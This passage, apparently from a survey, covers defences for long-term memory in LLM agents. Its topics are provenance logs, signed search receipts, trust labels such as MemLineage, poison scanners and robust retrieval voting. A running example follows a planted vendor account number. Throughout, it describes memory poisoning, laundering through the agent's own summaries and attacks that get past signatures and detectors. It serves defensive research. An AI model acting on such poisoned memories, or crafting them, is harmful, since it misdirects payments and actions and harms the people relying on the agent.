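An investigator may receive a leaked or copied memory without its log. Signed labels inside the memory are weak evidence in that case, because whoever took it can remove them. *MEMMARK* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) instead hides a watermark in the agent's choices. When an agent saves a fact, it often has several equally good options, such as two notes it could update or two ways of phrasing the same thing. It uses a secret key to choose among them without changing how likely each option is overall. Someone with the key can later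 check whether the choices match it.

Zhang and colleagues recovered all 40 bits of the hidden identifier from the final memory. They recovered none with signed labels alone and 15% with the wrong key. The average score on memory questions barely changed, from 0.2816 to 0.2804, but in one of the two memory systems, searches found 53% of the relevant evidence, down from 60%.

Heavy edits to a memory make the identifier harder to recover, and an average of 47% of it survived the strongest content edits. The method also relies on verification data stored alongside each memory, so an attacker who removed that data would probably defeat it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test every way an attacker might adapt. A watermark helps show whose system wrote a memory, which matters in a dispute over theft, but it wouldn't help the company decide whether to trust m9.

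### Drafts on memory provenance

Several Internet-Drafts from 2026 propose common formats for such records. *Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems* (Infantado and Leroux, 2026) defines a data model for memory that doesn't depend on one provider. *Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules* (Rampalli, 2026) connects memory to actions. For a payment, one signed record would refer to both the permission for it and the state of the memory behind it, and could show whether the agent relied on any quarantined entry. An auditor could then see that the company had authorized a payment but that the reason for it came from an untrusted web page.

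Rampalli warns that including a reference to the memory doesn't prove the reference is valid. Likewise, the software's statement about quarantine is unconfirmed until a verifier checks it against the memory's own log.

The system described in the IETF draft served more than 600 agents as of August, but nobody outside the project had yet built a verifier from the draft alone.

### What a search result can prove

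The checks so far concern what is in the memory, but the agent sees only what a search returns. Suppose an employee had phoned the vendor in session 18 and saved m14, a note that the vendor's bank account has not changed. In session 20, a dishonest search service could return m9 with a valid inclusion proof and leave out m14.

| Claim about the search in session 20 | What can establish it |
|---|---|
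| m9 is in the log | An inclusion proof |
| The service left out nothing that the search should return | A check that covers every entry, not only those returned |
| The ranking is correct | A repeat of the search, or a proof of the computation |
| The search used the latest memory | A recent root from a source the service doesn't control |

MutMem issues a signed receipt for every search. It first checks the signatures and history of each entry it is about to return and withholds any that fail. It then builds a Merkle tree over the results, which fixes their order, text and versions, and signs the root together with a hash of the request. The receipt can settle a later dispute over whether the agent saw m9, or whether it saw m9 in first or third place.

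Ferro and Schrock (2026), in *Signed Memory Projection Records for Verifiable AI Context Delivery*, propose a similar record that covers the exact bytes sent toward the model, including labels and line breaks. It also lists how many entries the software excluded for each of four reasons, such as a failed signature or lack of space. Every record must include a statement that it doesn't establish whether the model used the text or whether anyone authorized the resulting action.

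Both records are statements by the search software about its own output. A service that deliberately skipped m14 could sign an accurate list of what it returned. An auditor can catch this later by repeating the search and comparing the results with the record.

For a memory of 200 entries, repeating the search is the best option. At the speed that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, recomputing all the vectors would take about eight seconds. The auditor needs the question, the search settings and the memory as it stood at the time of the original search, so the log should record a hash of each. A search that works correctly can still miss an important entry. If it returns three entries and m14 ranks fourth, the agent never receives the correction.

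### Proving the search without revealing the data

An auditor can't repeat the search if a supplier owns the collection and won't share it. *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the data behind it. The supplier publishes a root for each version of its collection. When a customer disputes a list of search results, the supplier produces a short proof that the published search procedure returns exactly that list when run on that version.

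These proofs are expensive because the supplier must express the whole search as a fixed set of equations. Sorting is especially costly. In V3DB the supplier sorts the candidates outside the proof and then proves that the sorted list y contains the same items as the original list x, by showing that

∏(α − xᵢ) = ∏(α − yᵢ)

for a random number α. If the lists contained different items, the two products would almost certainly differ. The proof then needs to show only that the first k items are in order and that none of the others is closer to the question.

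Using this and similar shortcuts, Qiu and colleagues generated proofs up to 22 times as fast as a direct approach, with up to 40% less memory. Verification takes milliseconds. Generating the proof still takes the most work, so the supplier does it only when someone challenges a result.

V3DB proves that the supplier followed the search procedure, which is weaker than proving that nothing relevant is missing. To save work, the procedure divides the collection into groups, searches only the groups closest to the question, and compares compressed vectors. A supplier that follows it correctly may therefore still miss a good match in another group. Qiu and colleagues write that comparing the question with every vector would make the proof impractically large, but that applies to big collections. For 200 memories with 384-number vectors, a full comparison takes about 77,000 multiplications, which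 may be few enough to prove directly.

The proof also doesn't show whether the vectors match their text, so somebody still has to recompute them. That can slow other work on small devices. When Feretzakis and Papaspyridis checked eight passages a second on a Raspberry Pi 5, the language model on the same processor slowed by 23% to 31%.

Another way to check a search is to run it in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the computer's operator can't read or alter. The processor signs a hash of the program running there, so a customer can confirm that it's the right search program. Qiu and colleagues point out that the customer then has to trust the processor's manufacturer and assume that no secrets leak through side channels such as timing. The protected program also has to handle every search, whether or not anyone later disputes the result, while a supplier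 using V3DB generates a proof only on request.

### Old snapshots and split views

Trusted hardware is also vulnerable to rollback attacks, in which the operator restarts the protected program with an old copy of its stored data. The program may not detect that the data is out of date. *Rollbaccine* (2025) describes one of several defenses.

Rollback works against signed memories in general. If an intruder restores a backup from session 16, the memory contains m9 but not m14, and all its signatures are valid, including the one on its root. V3DB has the same gap, since its proofs apply to whichever version the supplier names, and Qiu and colleagues leave other software to establish which version is current. A verifier can detect the rollback only if it has newer information, such as a later root or the number of entries in the log, stored where the intruder can't roll it back too. Ferro and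 Schrock also require the recipient of a search record to set a maximum age for it, because an old record's signature stays valid indefinitely.

A dishonest log operator can also maintain two logs and show the auditor the one without m9. Each log passes every inclusion and consistency check, so an auditor who sees only one can't detect this split view. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) argues that Amazon's CloudTrail service has a related weakness. CloudTrail protects customers' activity logs with hashes, but Amazon is still the operator, so the arrangement fails if Amazon is a party to the dispute.

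The IETF draft relies on *witnesses*, outside parties that regularly fetch the latest root, check that it is consistent with the last one they saw, sign it, and publish the signature where the operator can't change it. Two people shown different logs can then compare them with the witnesses' copies. This protection depends on the witnesses being independent of the operator and of each other, so a company gains little by having its own IT department witness its log.

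Witnesses can also create false confidence. On first contact, a witness has no earlier root to compare with the new one, so its signature shows only that the operator signed something. The draft forbids verifiers to count such a signature as proof of an unbroken history. It also forbids them to take the operator's key from the record they are checking, since a forger can supply a matching key with a forged record. Two outside reviewers each found a case of this mistake in the project's own verifier, and the developers then found another in their instructions for running it.

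### Stolen keys and signed falsehoods

A thief with the signing key can write entries that pass every check. According to the IETF draft, nothing distinguishes the thief's signatures from real ones until the owner revokes the key. A witnessed log limits the damage, because the thief can add new entries but can't backdate them. If the company learns that someone stole the key on December 3, it can keep trusting entries that witnesses had covered by December 2 and review the rest. Without the log, the company would have to doubt everything the key had ever signed, because the thief could have backdated entries.

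An attacker doesn't need to steal a signing key if the agent itself writes the false entry. In a poisoning test, Saidi submitted 500 false passages through the normal process, and MutMem admitted and signed all of them. Separate labels marking the passages as probable poison kept them out of the search results. Ferro and Schrock likewise warn that a signed record can preserve poisoned content with high integrity.

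MutMem would sign m9 the same way, and its receipt would correctly show that the agent retrieved m9 in session 20. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that a signature on an entry establishes who signed it but not what it was derived from.

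## Tracing what each memory was made from

The purchasing agent really did write m9, so there is no forgery that a longer key or a better-protected log could help detect. To treat m9 with suspicion, a checker needs a record that the agent had m7 in its prompt when it wrote m9, and a web page in its prompt when it wrote m7.

Agents easily lose track of what a memory was made from. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had small open models write memories from sessions that included outside text. They asked the models for helpful memories and didn't mention sources. In test cases derived from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that handle banking, travel and office work, 96% to 100% of the memories presented the outside text as the user's own history, an established procedure or a confirmation. With one model, 99% of the memories had lost their origin,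 but the agent later carried out the attack's harmful action in only 8% of cases. A low attack success rate therefore doesn't show that an agent has kept track of its memories' sources.

### How MemLineage labels entries

*MemLineage* (Ciyan Ouyang and Rui Hou, May 2026) describes a memory system that signs and logs every entry and records which earlier entries each one came from. Each entry has one of four numbered labels, and a higher number means less trust.

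| Number | Label | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Trusted | The user's requests, and entries that the user authorized |
| 1 | Derived-trusted | Entries that the model wrote from safe sources |
| 2 | Derived-untrusted | Entries that the model wrote from an unsafe source |
| 3 | External | Web pages, outside documents and messages from agents that the company doesn't control |

The entries form a graph. An arrow runs from a parent p to a new entry c if p was in the model's prompt when it wrote c. The arrows can't form a loop, because an entry can only come from earlier ones. Each arrow, or link, has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1, which estimates how much p influenced c. The operator chooses a threshold τ, and the software computes the label of a new entry as

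trust(c) = max over parents p of 1[w(p, c) > τ] · trust(p),

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. In other words, the software ignores weakly linked parents and gives the new entry the worst label among the rest. Because the rule takes a maximum and not an average, an entry with one untrusted parent stays untrusted however many trusted parents it also has.

A separate program, called a gate, checks sensitive actions such as payments, emails and running code before they happen. It looks up the labels of the memories that supplied the action's details. If any of those labels is 2 or 3, the gate can block the action or ask the user. The agent can still use an untrusted memory to answer ordinary questions.

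Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label persists along a chain of entries. If every link in the chain p₀ → p₁ → … → p_k has a weight above τ and p₀ has label 2 or 3, then p_k also has label 2 or 3.

The proof is by induction on the number of links. With no links, the chain consists of p₀ alone, and the claim is the assumption. Suppose the claim holds for chains of k − 1 links, so p_{k−1} has a label of at least 2. The link from p_{k−1} to p_k has a weight above τ, so the maximum that determines the label of p_k includes the label of p_{k−1}, and p_k therefore has a label of at least 2.

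The proof holds regardless of how much time passes between the steps or how thoroughly the agent rewrites the text, but only if every link has a recorded weight above τ. Anyone who can hide a derivation from the software that estimates the links can therefore defeat the rule.

### The rule applied to m7 and m9

Suppose the company's software labels the vendor's web page 3 and the company's payment policy 0, and estimates these invented weights:

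| New entry | Parent | Parent's label | Weight of link |
|---|---|---|---|
| m7 | Vendor's web page | 3 | 0.9 |
| m9 | m7 | 3 | 0.6 |
| m9 | Payment policy | 0 | 0.8 |

With τ = 0.3, all three links count. m7 gets label 3 from the web page, and m9 gets max(3, 0) = 3. Going by the table of labels, m9 should get 2, but the formula can only copy a parent's number. The gate treats both labels as untrusted. When the agent tries to pay the invoice in session 20, the gate stops the payment because the account number came from an entry with label 3.

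With τ = 0.7, the link from m7 to m9 no longer counts. That leaves the payment policy as m9's only parent, so m9 gets label 0 and the money goes to the attacker. The signature on m9 is valid in both cases.

The label is part of the signed record for m9, so it remains even if somebody later deletes m7.

### Links that weaken over several steps

An agent may summarize a web page, then summarize the summary, and so on for several sessions. A model that judges each link may become less sure as the wording drifts. Ouyang and Hou represent this with weights that start at 0.9 and fall by 30% at each step:

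w_k = 0.9 · 0.7^(k−1).

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of link | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.441 | 0.309 | 0.216 |

The rule compares each weight with τ separately rather than multiplying the weights together, so the untrusted label reaches the end of the chain as long as every weight exceeds τ. In a chain of five steps, the last link has the lowest weight, 0.216, so any τ below 0.216 preserves the label.

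The paper nevertheless advises a threshold of 0.10 or less for five steps, because Ouyang and Hou tested only seven thresholds and 0.10 was the highest of them below 0.216. The next one, 0.30, lost the label at the fifth step. By the theorem, 0.20 would also work for this schedule, but it could lose the label if the judge scored the last link slightly lower.

A higher threshold is less strict, because the software needs stronger evidence before it counts an untrusted parent. Testing a single rewrite can also mislead an operator into thinking a threshold is safe. With a threshold of 0.5, the software keeps the label across the first link, which has a weight of 0.9, but loses it at the third step.

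Ouyang and Hou chose this schedule and fed it to the software through a script, so it doesn't show how quickly a real judge's scores would fall. There is some evidence that long chains are harder to trace. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests NeuroTaint, which looks for a source's meaning in later text and actions. In 400 scenarios, it missed 13 real flows of information and raised 16 false alarms. In ten of the misses, repeated paraphrasing or a long delay had left only an indirect trace of the source. Most false alarms involved text on the same topic as the source, or facts the model could produce without the source.

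### Three ways to estimate a link

The simplest method gives a weight of 1 to everything that was in the prompt. The software only has to keep a list of what it put there, and the method misses nothing on that list. If the agent doesn't declare any parents for a new entry, MemLineage uses the latest search results as its parents. But the method also counts entries that had no effect. If m7 is in the prompt when the agent writes a note about delivery hours, the note becomes untrusted at any threshold below 1.

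Another method uses a second language model as a judge to score how much each parent influenced the new entry. This can spare the note about delivery hours, but it requires an extra model call for every write, and the judge can be wrong. The judge also has to read text that an attacker may have written. Ouyang and Hou pass that text as quoted data and tell the judge not to follow any instructions in it. They acknowledge that this reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

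A third method reads the model's attention weights, the internal numbers that determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. *AttnTrace* (2025) includes a simple version as a baseline. For a text C with |C| tokens and an output Y, the score is

(1/|C|) Σᵢ ATTN(Cᵢ, Y),

where ATTN(Cᵢ, Y) is the average attention between the i-th token of the text and the tokens of the output. Dividing by |C| keeps a long document from scoring highly just because it is long. MemLineage's formula instead adds up the attention from all parts of the model, and that total can exceed 1, so it would need rescaling before anyone could compare it with τ. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which commercial services usually don't offer. Ouyang and Hou call it the strongest of the three but left testing it to later work, so they have no results to support that ranking.

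All three methods estimate only influence. As Wang and colleagues point out, a false memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything.

Data can also influence an action without leaving a trace in the text. Suppose the agent checks a web page to see whether a supplier is still in business, then renews an order. The order contains nothing from the page, but the page determined whether the agent renewed it. A judge that compares the wording of the order with the page could easily miss this connection. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that first writes its plan as a short program. If a step runs only when some condition holds, it inherits the labels of the data in the condition, even if it uses none of that data.

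### When no link is strong enough

If none of an entry's parents has a weight above τ, MemLineage labels the entry trusted. Ouyang and Hou argue that the software shouldn't invent an untrusted ancestor without evidence, but concede that this default is the most permissive one for the gate. The default can fail even without an attack. When the judging model times out, MemLineage records a low weight, which the paper describes as the safe choice, but that low weight can cause entry m9 to be labeled trusted.

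An operator can reverse the default and treat entries without parents as untrusted. Ouyang and Hou worked out how this stricter rule would affect four harmless workflows. It blocked one, in which a user saves a reminder to send an email and the agent acts on it later. The reminder has no parents because the user wrote it directly, so the operator would have to attach a trusted source to each such reminder or ask the user to confirm the action.

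*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) measured a higher cost when testing a reimplementation of this kind of lineage check with three language models.

| If the source is unclear | Attacks through the agent's own summaries | Attacks through a trusted tool | Legitimate actions with clear sources | Legitimate actions with unclear sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the entry | 78% succeed | 74% succeed | 100% allowed | 100% allowed |
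| Don't trust it | 0% succeed | 74% succeed | 100% allowed | 0% allowed |

Reversing the default stopped laundering through summaries, but it also blocked every legitimate action whose sources were unclear. How much this would affect a company depends on how often sources are unclear, which the test doesn't show. Sources should rarely be unclear with the everything-in-context method, because the software already has a list of what was in the prompt.

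Neither default affected attacks through a trusted tool, such as a supplier directory that suppliers can edit. There, the graph contains a strong link, but it leads to a source the software wrongly trusts. Ouyang and Hou class tool output as a semi-trusted source, but none of their four labels corresponds to that class.

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) shows the same weakness in small demonstrations under artificial conditions. A coding assistant's memory gave little weight to web content, so it ignored a false web claim that a project had moved to a different database. When the same claim arrived through a trusted tool, the attack succeeded every time. The success rate fell back to zero once the software kept the original web label on the claim as it passed through the tool. The memory also rejected a correct update from a low-trust source.

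Louck's own design trusts a tool's output only if the tool is on an approved list and everything that went into the call was trusted too. In a benchmark with eight models, laundering attacks succeeded 47% of the time against the lineage check and never against Louck's design. This guarantee depends on the software labeling each source correctly when it arrives.

### What the tests of MemLineage measured

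Ouyang and Hou compared three defenses in a scripted test program.

| Defense | Poisoned entry signed with an unknown key | Poisoned entry signed by the agent | Laundered summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| Signatures and log only | Stopped | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| MemLineage | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

The first two attacks imitate AgentPoison and MemoryGraft. Signatures stopped the AgentPoison version because the planted entries carried a key the verifier didn't recognize. Signatures failed in the other two cases for the same reason they fail on m9.

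The script fixed both the attacker's text and the agent's behavior, so each cell in the table is a single yes-or-no result, not a success rate. MemLineage also used the everything-in-context method in this test. The table is good evidence that labels can pass from one entry to the next and trigger the gate, but not evidence about judged weights. When Ouyang and Hou ran the three attacks once with a live model, GPT-5.3-Codex, none succeeded even without a defense. They attribute this to the user's request, which gave the model no reason to take the harmful action.

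A more realistic test used two sessions. In the first, the agent summarized an outside vendor's document and saved the summary. In the second, it retrieved only the summary and could send an email the attacker wanted sent.

| Model | Trials per defense | Harmful emails without a defense | Harmful emails with MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 20 | 25% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10 | 20% | 0% |
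| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 0% | 0% |

The 25% rate comes from five emails in 20 trials. The 95% confidence intervals are 11% to 47% without a defense and 0% to 16% with MemLineage, so they overlap slightly. For GPT-5.4-mini, the difference is only two emails. The results are consistent with the gate working, but estimating how often it fails would take a much larger test.

Ouyang and Hou also tested the gate on six banking cases from AgentDojo, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal. With AgentDojo's ordinary attack, the attacker succeeded in one case without a defense and in none with MemLineage. They then made the test harder by having the agent treat workflow records in tool output as trusted instructions.

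| Defense | Successful attacks | Completed user tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Signatures only | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| MemLineage, blocking the action | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| MemLineage, removing untrusted text and retrying | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| MemLineage, replacing the attacker's values | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Blocking a payment protects the money but can leave the bill unpaid. Retrying completed more tasks, but the agent kept attempting the same payment, and the gate blocked 31 calls across the six cases. Replacing the attacker's account number with one from a trusted bill needed only four blocks and four replacements. This test used the benchmark's own data as the trusted source of invoices, which a company would have to build for itself. AgentDojo has no memory that lasts between sessions, so these cases test the gate but not whether labels survive.

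Signing and saving an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds, and checking eight retrieved entries took about 0.7. Those times exclude the extra call to the judging model, which would take far longer than everything else combined.

### Labels the model reads and labels that software enforces

A label can be a note in the prompt, which the model may ignore, or a field that a program checks before an action. The Arcade.dev test mentioned earlier used a note, a warning that cut one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. Argha explains in *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default* that the server adds this warning to stored text and tells the agent that the text may be out of date.

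Argha's summary doesn't give the number of trials or the design, and Argha acknowledges that the system doesn't address some kinds of attack. The Agentic AI Foundation calls the result "a large improvement and a terrible security boundary". If an attacker could plant three entries, each with an independent one-in-three chance of working, at least one would work about 70% of the time.

Xu and colleagues compared the two kinds of label directly. They had the model that writes memories include readable notes on where the information came from, then tested the agent with and without a gate. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

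| Test | Ordinary memories | Memories with readable source notes | Source records and a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented cases, Qwen2.5-3B | 87% | 97% | 0% |
| Invented cases, Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo cases, Qwen2.5-3B | 8% | 22% | 0% |

The readable notes didn't help, and in the AgentDojo cases attacks succeeded more often with them. This needn't contradict Argha's result, because there the server wrote an explicit warning, while in this test a small model wrote the notes as part of the memory itself.

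The gate in this test reads source records that only the platform can write, not the wording of a memory. It allows a payment only if the user has confirmed the details. For m9, it would match the account number in the proposed payment to the number from the web page and ask the employee to confirm it. In these tests, the gate allowed every confirmed legitimate action. Without reliable source records, it still stopped every attack, but in the invented cases it also blocked every legitimate action.

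The gate depends on those records being complete and accurate. When Xu and colleagues deleted 20% of the source information, no attack got through, but the agent completed only 81% of legitimate actions. When they forged 10% of the confirmations, about 9% of attacks succeeded. The gate would also fail if an employee confirmed the false account number without phoning the vendor.

### When most of the memory becomes untrusted

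A rule that always passes on the worst label can eventually mark almost everything as untrusted. Suppose a share u of the purchasing agent's memories is untrusted, and the agent has three memories in its prompt whenever it writes a new one. If the search picked them at random, and every parent counted, the new entry would be untrusted with probability

1 − (1 − u)³.

With 10 untrusted entries out of 200, u is 5% and the probability is about 14%. When half the memory is untrusted, the probability is 87.5%. It is larger than u for any u between 0 and 1, so entries that the agent derives from its memory keep raising the untrusted share. Real searches favor related entries, which would concentrate the labels in certain topics. New entries directly from users would slow the spread, but the rule never removes a label.

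Computer security researchers call this label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated it in groups of agents sharing a task of 20 tool calls. Their labels marked secret data instead of untrusted data, but each agent still took on the most restrictive label it had met. When all messages passed through a central agent, the share of tool calls that ran with the restrictive label was about five percentage points higher than in an ideal arrangement with direct connections. Adding more agents reduced the spread, as did giving the sensitive tools to a few of them, but no arrangement stopped it. The simulation didn't include a language model, so it can't show how much useful work a real company would lose.

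How much text shares a label also affects how much of the memory stays usable. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command-line program for agents that gives each file one label and keeps it between sessions. If an agent keeps all its notes on suppliers in one file, a single line from a web page makes the whole file untrusted. The program also passes on a file's label when a command opens the file without reading it. According to *AgentKernel* (2026), giving everything in a session the worst label found there would make most of the memory unusable, so that system labels individual entries instead. The software then has to work out which entries affected which, and a missed link leaves an untrusted entry labeled as trusted.

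Labels can also apply to parts of an entry. Xu and colleagues give each claim in a memory the trust level of its least trusted source. In m9, the 30-day rule would keep the authority of the company policy, while the account number would have only that of the web page. Ouyang and Hou tested a similar idea at the gate, using 13 legitimate actions whose prompts mixed trusted and untrusted text. A rule that labeled the whole prompt blocked all 13, while one that checked the source of each detail, such as the recipient, let the agent complete nine and still kept out all the attacker's values. Ouyang and Hou wrote the scenarios themselves, so this result doesn't establish a typical success rate.

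Another approach is to write the entry again with fewer sources. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that finds the inputs that influenced a model's answer and runs the model again with only those. Suppose the agent wrote its note about delivery hours with m7 in the prompt. The software could run the model again without m7 and save the new note as trusted, because m7 was no longer in the prompt. Doing the same for m9 would correctly fail, because without m7 the model has no account number to write down. The method requires at least one more model call per entry. Costa and colleagues write that the new answers are about as useful as the originals.

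*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much information an output carries from each labeled source. This would distinguish a note that copies an account number from one that merely had the number nearby. However, it would again require choosing a threshold, which could miss a copied bank account number because the number contains so little information.

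None of these methods helps when a label is correct but no longer useful. Suppose an employee phones the vendor and confirms that a new account number is genuine. The memory that contains it still came from a web page, so the gate will keep stopping payments. Gregory and colleagues conclude that companies need a controlled way to lift labels. For untrusted data this means endorsement, in which an authorized person or process decides to treat an entry as trusted. *PerMIT* (2026) draws on older research into how to keep an attacker from influencing such decisions.

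## Scanning for poison and limiting what it can do

Someone deciding whether to endorse m9 will probably start by reading it. A company with thousands of entries would want software to do that, and several research groups have built such scanners. The scanners work well against the attacks they were designed to catch, but a plausible false statement, such as a wrong account number, contains much less for them to detect. Other researchers leave the poison in place and try to limit how often it changes an answer.

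### Detectors built around one attack

Many poisoned entries look harmless when read alone. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a memory that advises an agent to always prioritize urgent-looking emails. The advice sounds reasonable, but it would also lead the agent to prioritize a phishing email that looks urgent. The paper cites a benchmark in which detectors based on language models missed 66% of poisoned memories. The safety classifiers in *The Misattribution Gap* also performed poorly.

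Saidi's MutMem did far better, but the test used one fixed attack. The 500 false passages that MutMem signed came from PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack, with five passages for each of 100 questions. MutMem's classifier looks for several passages from one session that open with the same unusual, question-like wording, which helps a passage rank high when somebody asks that question. A single such passage stays "unverified", but once others like it arrive, the classifier labels the whole group as likely poison. It labeled 400 of the passages as MutMem saved them and the other 100, the first in each group, shortly afterwards.

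By the end, all 500 false passages had the label, and so did 4 of 18,808 clean ones. When Saidi switched the labels off, false passages reached the top five results for 94 of the 100 questions, and the agent answered 40% correctly. With the labels on, none did, and the agent answered 65% correctly, close to its 68% without an attack.

However, Saidi had tuned the classifier on the same passages, and acknowledges that the test doesn't show how well it would detect an unfamiliar attack. An attacker could vary the openings or spread the passages over several sessions. m9 would get through without either tactic, because it is a single entry and reads like a payment rule. MutMem keeps the labeled passage and signs each change of label, which would be useful even with a weaker detector, because a person can later correct a mistake and see who or what made it.

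*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack and a scanner for it, SENTINEL. The attacker writes entries that look like the agent's own notes, claiming that a safety check has already been done. For example, a note might say that a batch of patient records passed all its checks upstream, so they need not be repeated. After three such notes, the attacker adds ten more that cite a growing history of successful runs. An agent that imports patient records then skipped validation in all 50 trials with each of three models. In question answering and shopping, where the agent had other evidence in its prompt, the attack worked about half the time.

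SENTINEL has five layers, but removing any one of the first four made no difference to the result on patient records. The fifth scores an entry on five signals, each between 0 and 1, and rejects it if

F = 0.2 (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅) > 0.5.

The signals are a decision log from an outside source, a claim to more earlier runs than the store contains, a high density of stock phrases such as "established pattern", a claim of perfect success over many runs, and an opening typical of log entries. The scanner rejects a note only if it shows at least three of these signals. SENTINEL cut the attack's success rate to 0% for patient records and shopping and to 6% for question answering. It rejected none of 326 genuine notes, so the true rate of false rejections could still be as high as about 1%.

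These results are weak evidence of how well the scanner would work against other attackers, because Karamchandani and colleagues took the list of stock phrases from their own attack's templates. When they tried an attacker who knew the patterns and paraphrased to avoid them, the scanner gave no significant protection. The scanner probably wouldn't even score m9, because m9 doesn't look like a log of past decisions.

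Deshmukh and Das's *MemShield* examines metadata instead, on the grounds that coordinated attacks leave traces there even if the text looks normal. For example, paraphrasing wouldn't hide a burst of entries from a few accounts. But m9 came from an ordinary session, so there is no burst to detect.

### A theorem about content filters

In June 2026 Sharma claimed to prove that no filter of this kind can guarantee protection in the worst case. The theorem covers any filter f(m, q) that decides from the text alone whether to admit memory m for question q, and that always makes the same decision for the same pair. According to the theorem, an attacker with unlimited resources can always write an entry that the filter admits and that makes the agent give a false answer.

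The proof builds the entry in four steps:

1. Compute the vector of the target question.
2. Assume that some fluent text has a vector as close to it as the attacker likes.
3. Take a long text of this kind and add a false claim. The claim is a small part of the text, so the vector hardly moves.
4. The result is relevant, fluent and false. Since it passes any threshold the filter might apply, the filter admits it.

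The last step doesn't follow. It works for a filter that tests only relevance and fluency, but the theorem covers every filter that reads the text, including one that could recognize the false claim. The simplest counterexample is a filter that rejects everything. No false entry gets past it, and although it leaves the agent with no memory, the theorem doesn't require a filter to admit anything. A more useful counterexample is a filter that admits only exact copies of ten texts approved by the legal department. It decides by content alone, and an attacker can't get a new claim past it.

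In an experiment that Sharma presents as confirmation, a filter that combined a keyword blacklist, a measure of randomness in the text and a check for unusual meaning stopped none of the attacks that used fluent false policies. The result is good evidence against this filter and similar ones, but it can't support a claim about all filters.

A narrower claim still holds, and it rules out certifying an ordinary memory by reading it. A filter that sees only the text must treat identical texts identically. Suppose m9 gives a certain account number. The entry is correct if the vendor has moved to that account, but the same words are poison if the account belongs to a thief. The filter must admit the entry in both cases or reject it in both. Adding randomness doesn't help, because the filter would still admit it with the same probability in both. The company therefore has to accept some false updates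 or block some genuine ones, unless it uses information from outside the text.

Sharma concludes that this information has to be provenance recorded when an entry is written, but a phone call to the vendor or a trusted list of account numbers would also work. *MemLineage* makes a similar point about laundered entries, which look like any other summary unless the store records their origin.

### Outvoting the poison

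If a company can't find the bad entries, it can still try to prevent a small number of them from determining the answer. The best-known methods come from research on document retrieval.

The defense in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has the model answer the question from each retrieved passage separately, then combines the answers. For a multiple-choice question, they can be combined by a simple vote. Suppose a search returns ten passages, one of them poisoned, and the nine good ones give six votes for A and three for B. B can get at most four votes, so the answer is A whatever the attacker writes.

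Their system, RobustRAG, can extend this idea to free text by counting keywords. Each separate answer adds at most one to a keyword's count, and the model writes the final answer from the keywords whose counts pass a threshold. To certify a question, the software works out which keywords the attacker could push over that threshold, has the model answer with every possible combination of them, and takes the worst result.

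On questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack and could guarantee a correct answer to 38% even with a limited number of bad passages. Ordinary RAG answered 69% correctly and could guarantee none. The certification procedure compares the worst answer with a known correct one, so it can measure robustness on a test set but can't guarantee that answers to a company's new questions will be right.

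*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps whole passages instead of keywords. The model again answers from each passage separately. A second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the software keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with higher-ranked passages. This is practical for up to about 20 passages, which have roughly a million possible subsets. In one test with a small Llama model, the attacker put a malicious instruction in the last of ten passages. Ordinary RAG answered 13% of the questions correctly, and ReliabilityRAG answered 68%.

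Shen and colleagues also prove that, if at most a fifth of the passages are bad and the contradiction test is accurate enough, the chance of keeping a bad passage falls exponentially as the number of passages grows. To be accurate enough with g good passages, the test must wrongly flag a contradiction between two good answers less than 1/(2g) of the time. That limit is 6.25% for eight good passages, and it gets tighter with each one added. The model they used scores about 91% on a standard benchmark, but that score counts every kind of mistake, so it doesn't show whether the model meets the requirement.

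Both methods need the right answer to appear in several passages. Xiang and colleagues note that the problem is solvable only when useful clean passages outnumber poisoned ones. Web searches often meet this condition, but an agent may have recorded a fact only once. If the purchasing agent has one entry with the vendor's real account number, the false number in m7 and m9 wins the vote two to one.

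Sharma objects that both methods assume a fixed corpus, indexed before the questions arrived, whereas an attacker can keep writing to a live memory. But the proofs require only a limit on the number of bad passages in the search results, regardless of how they got there. In a live memory, though, a limit that holds in session 12 may no longer hold in session 20.

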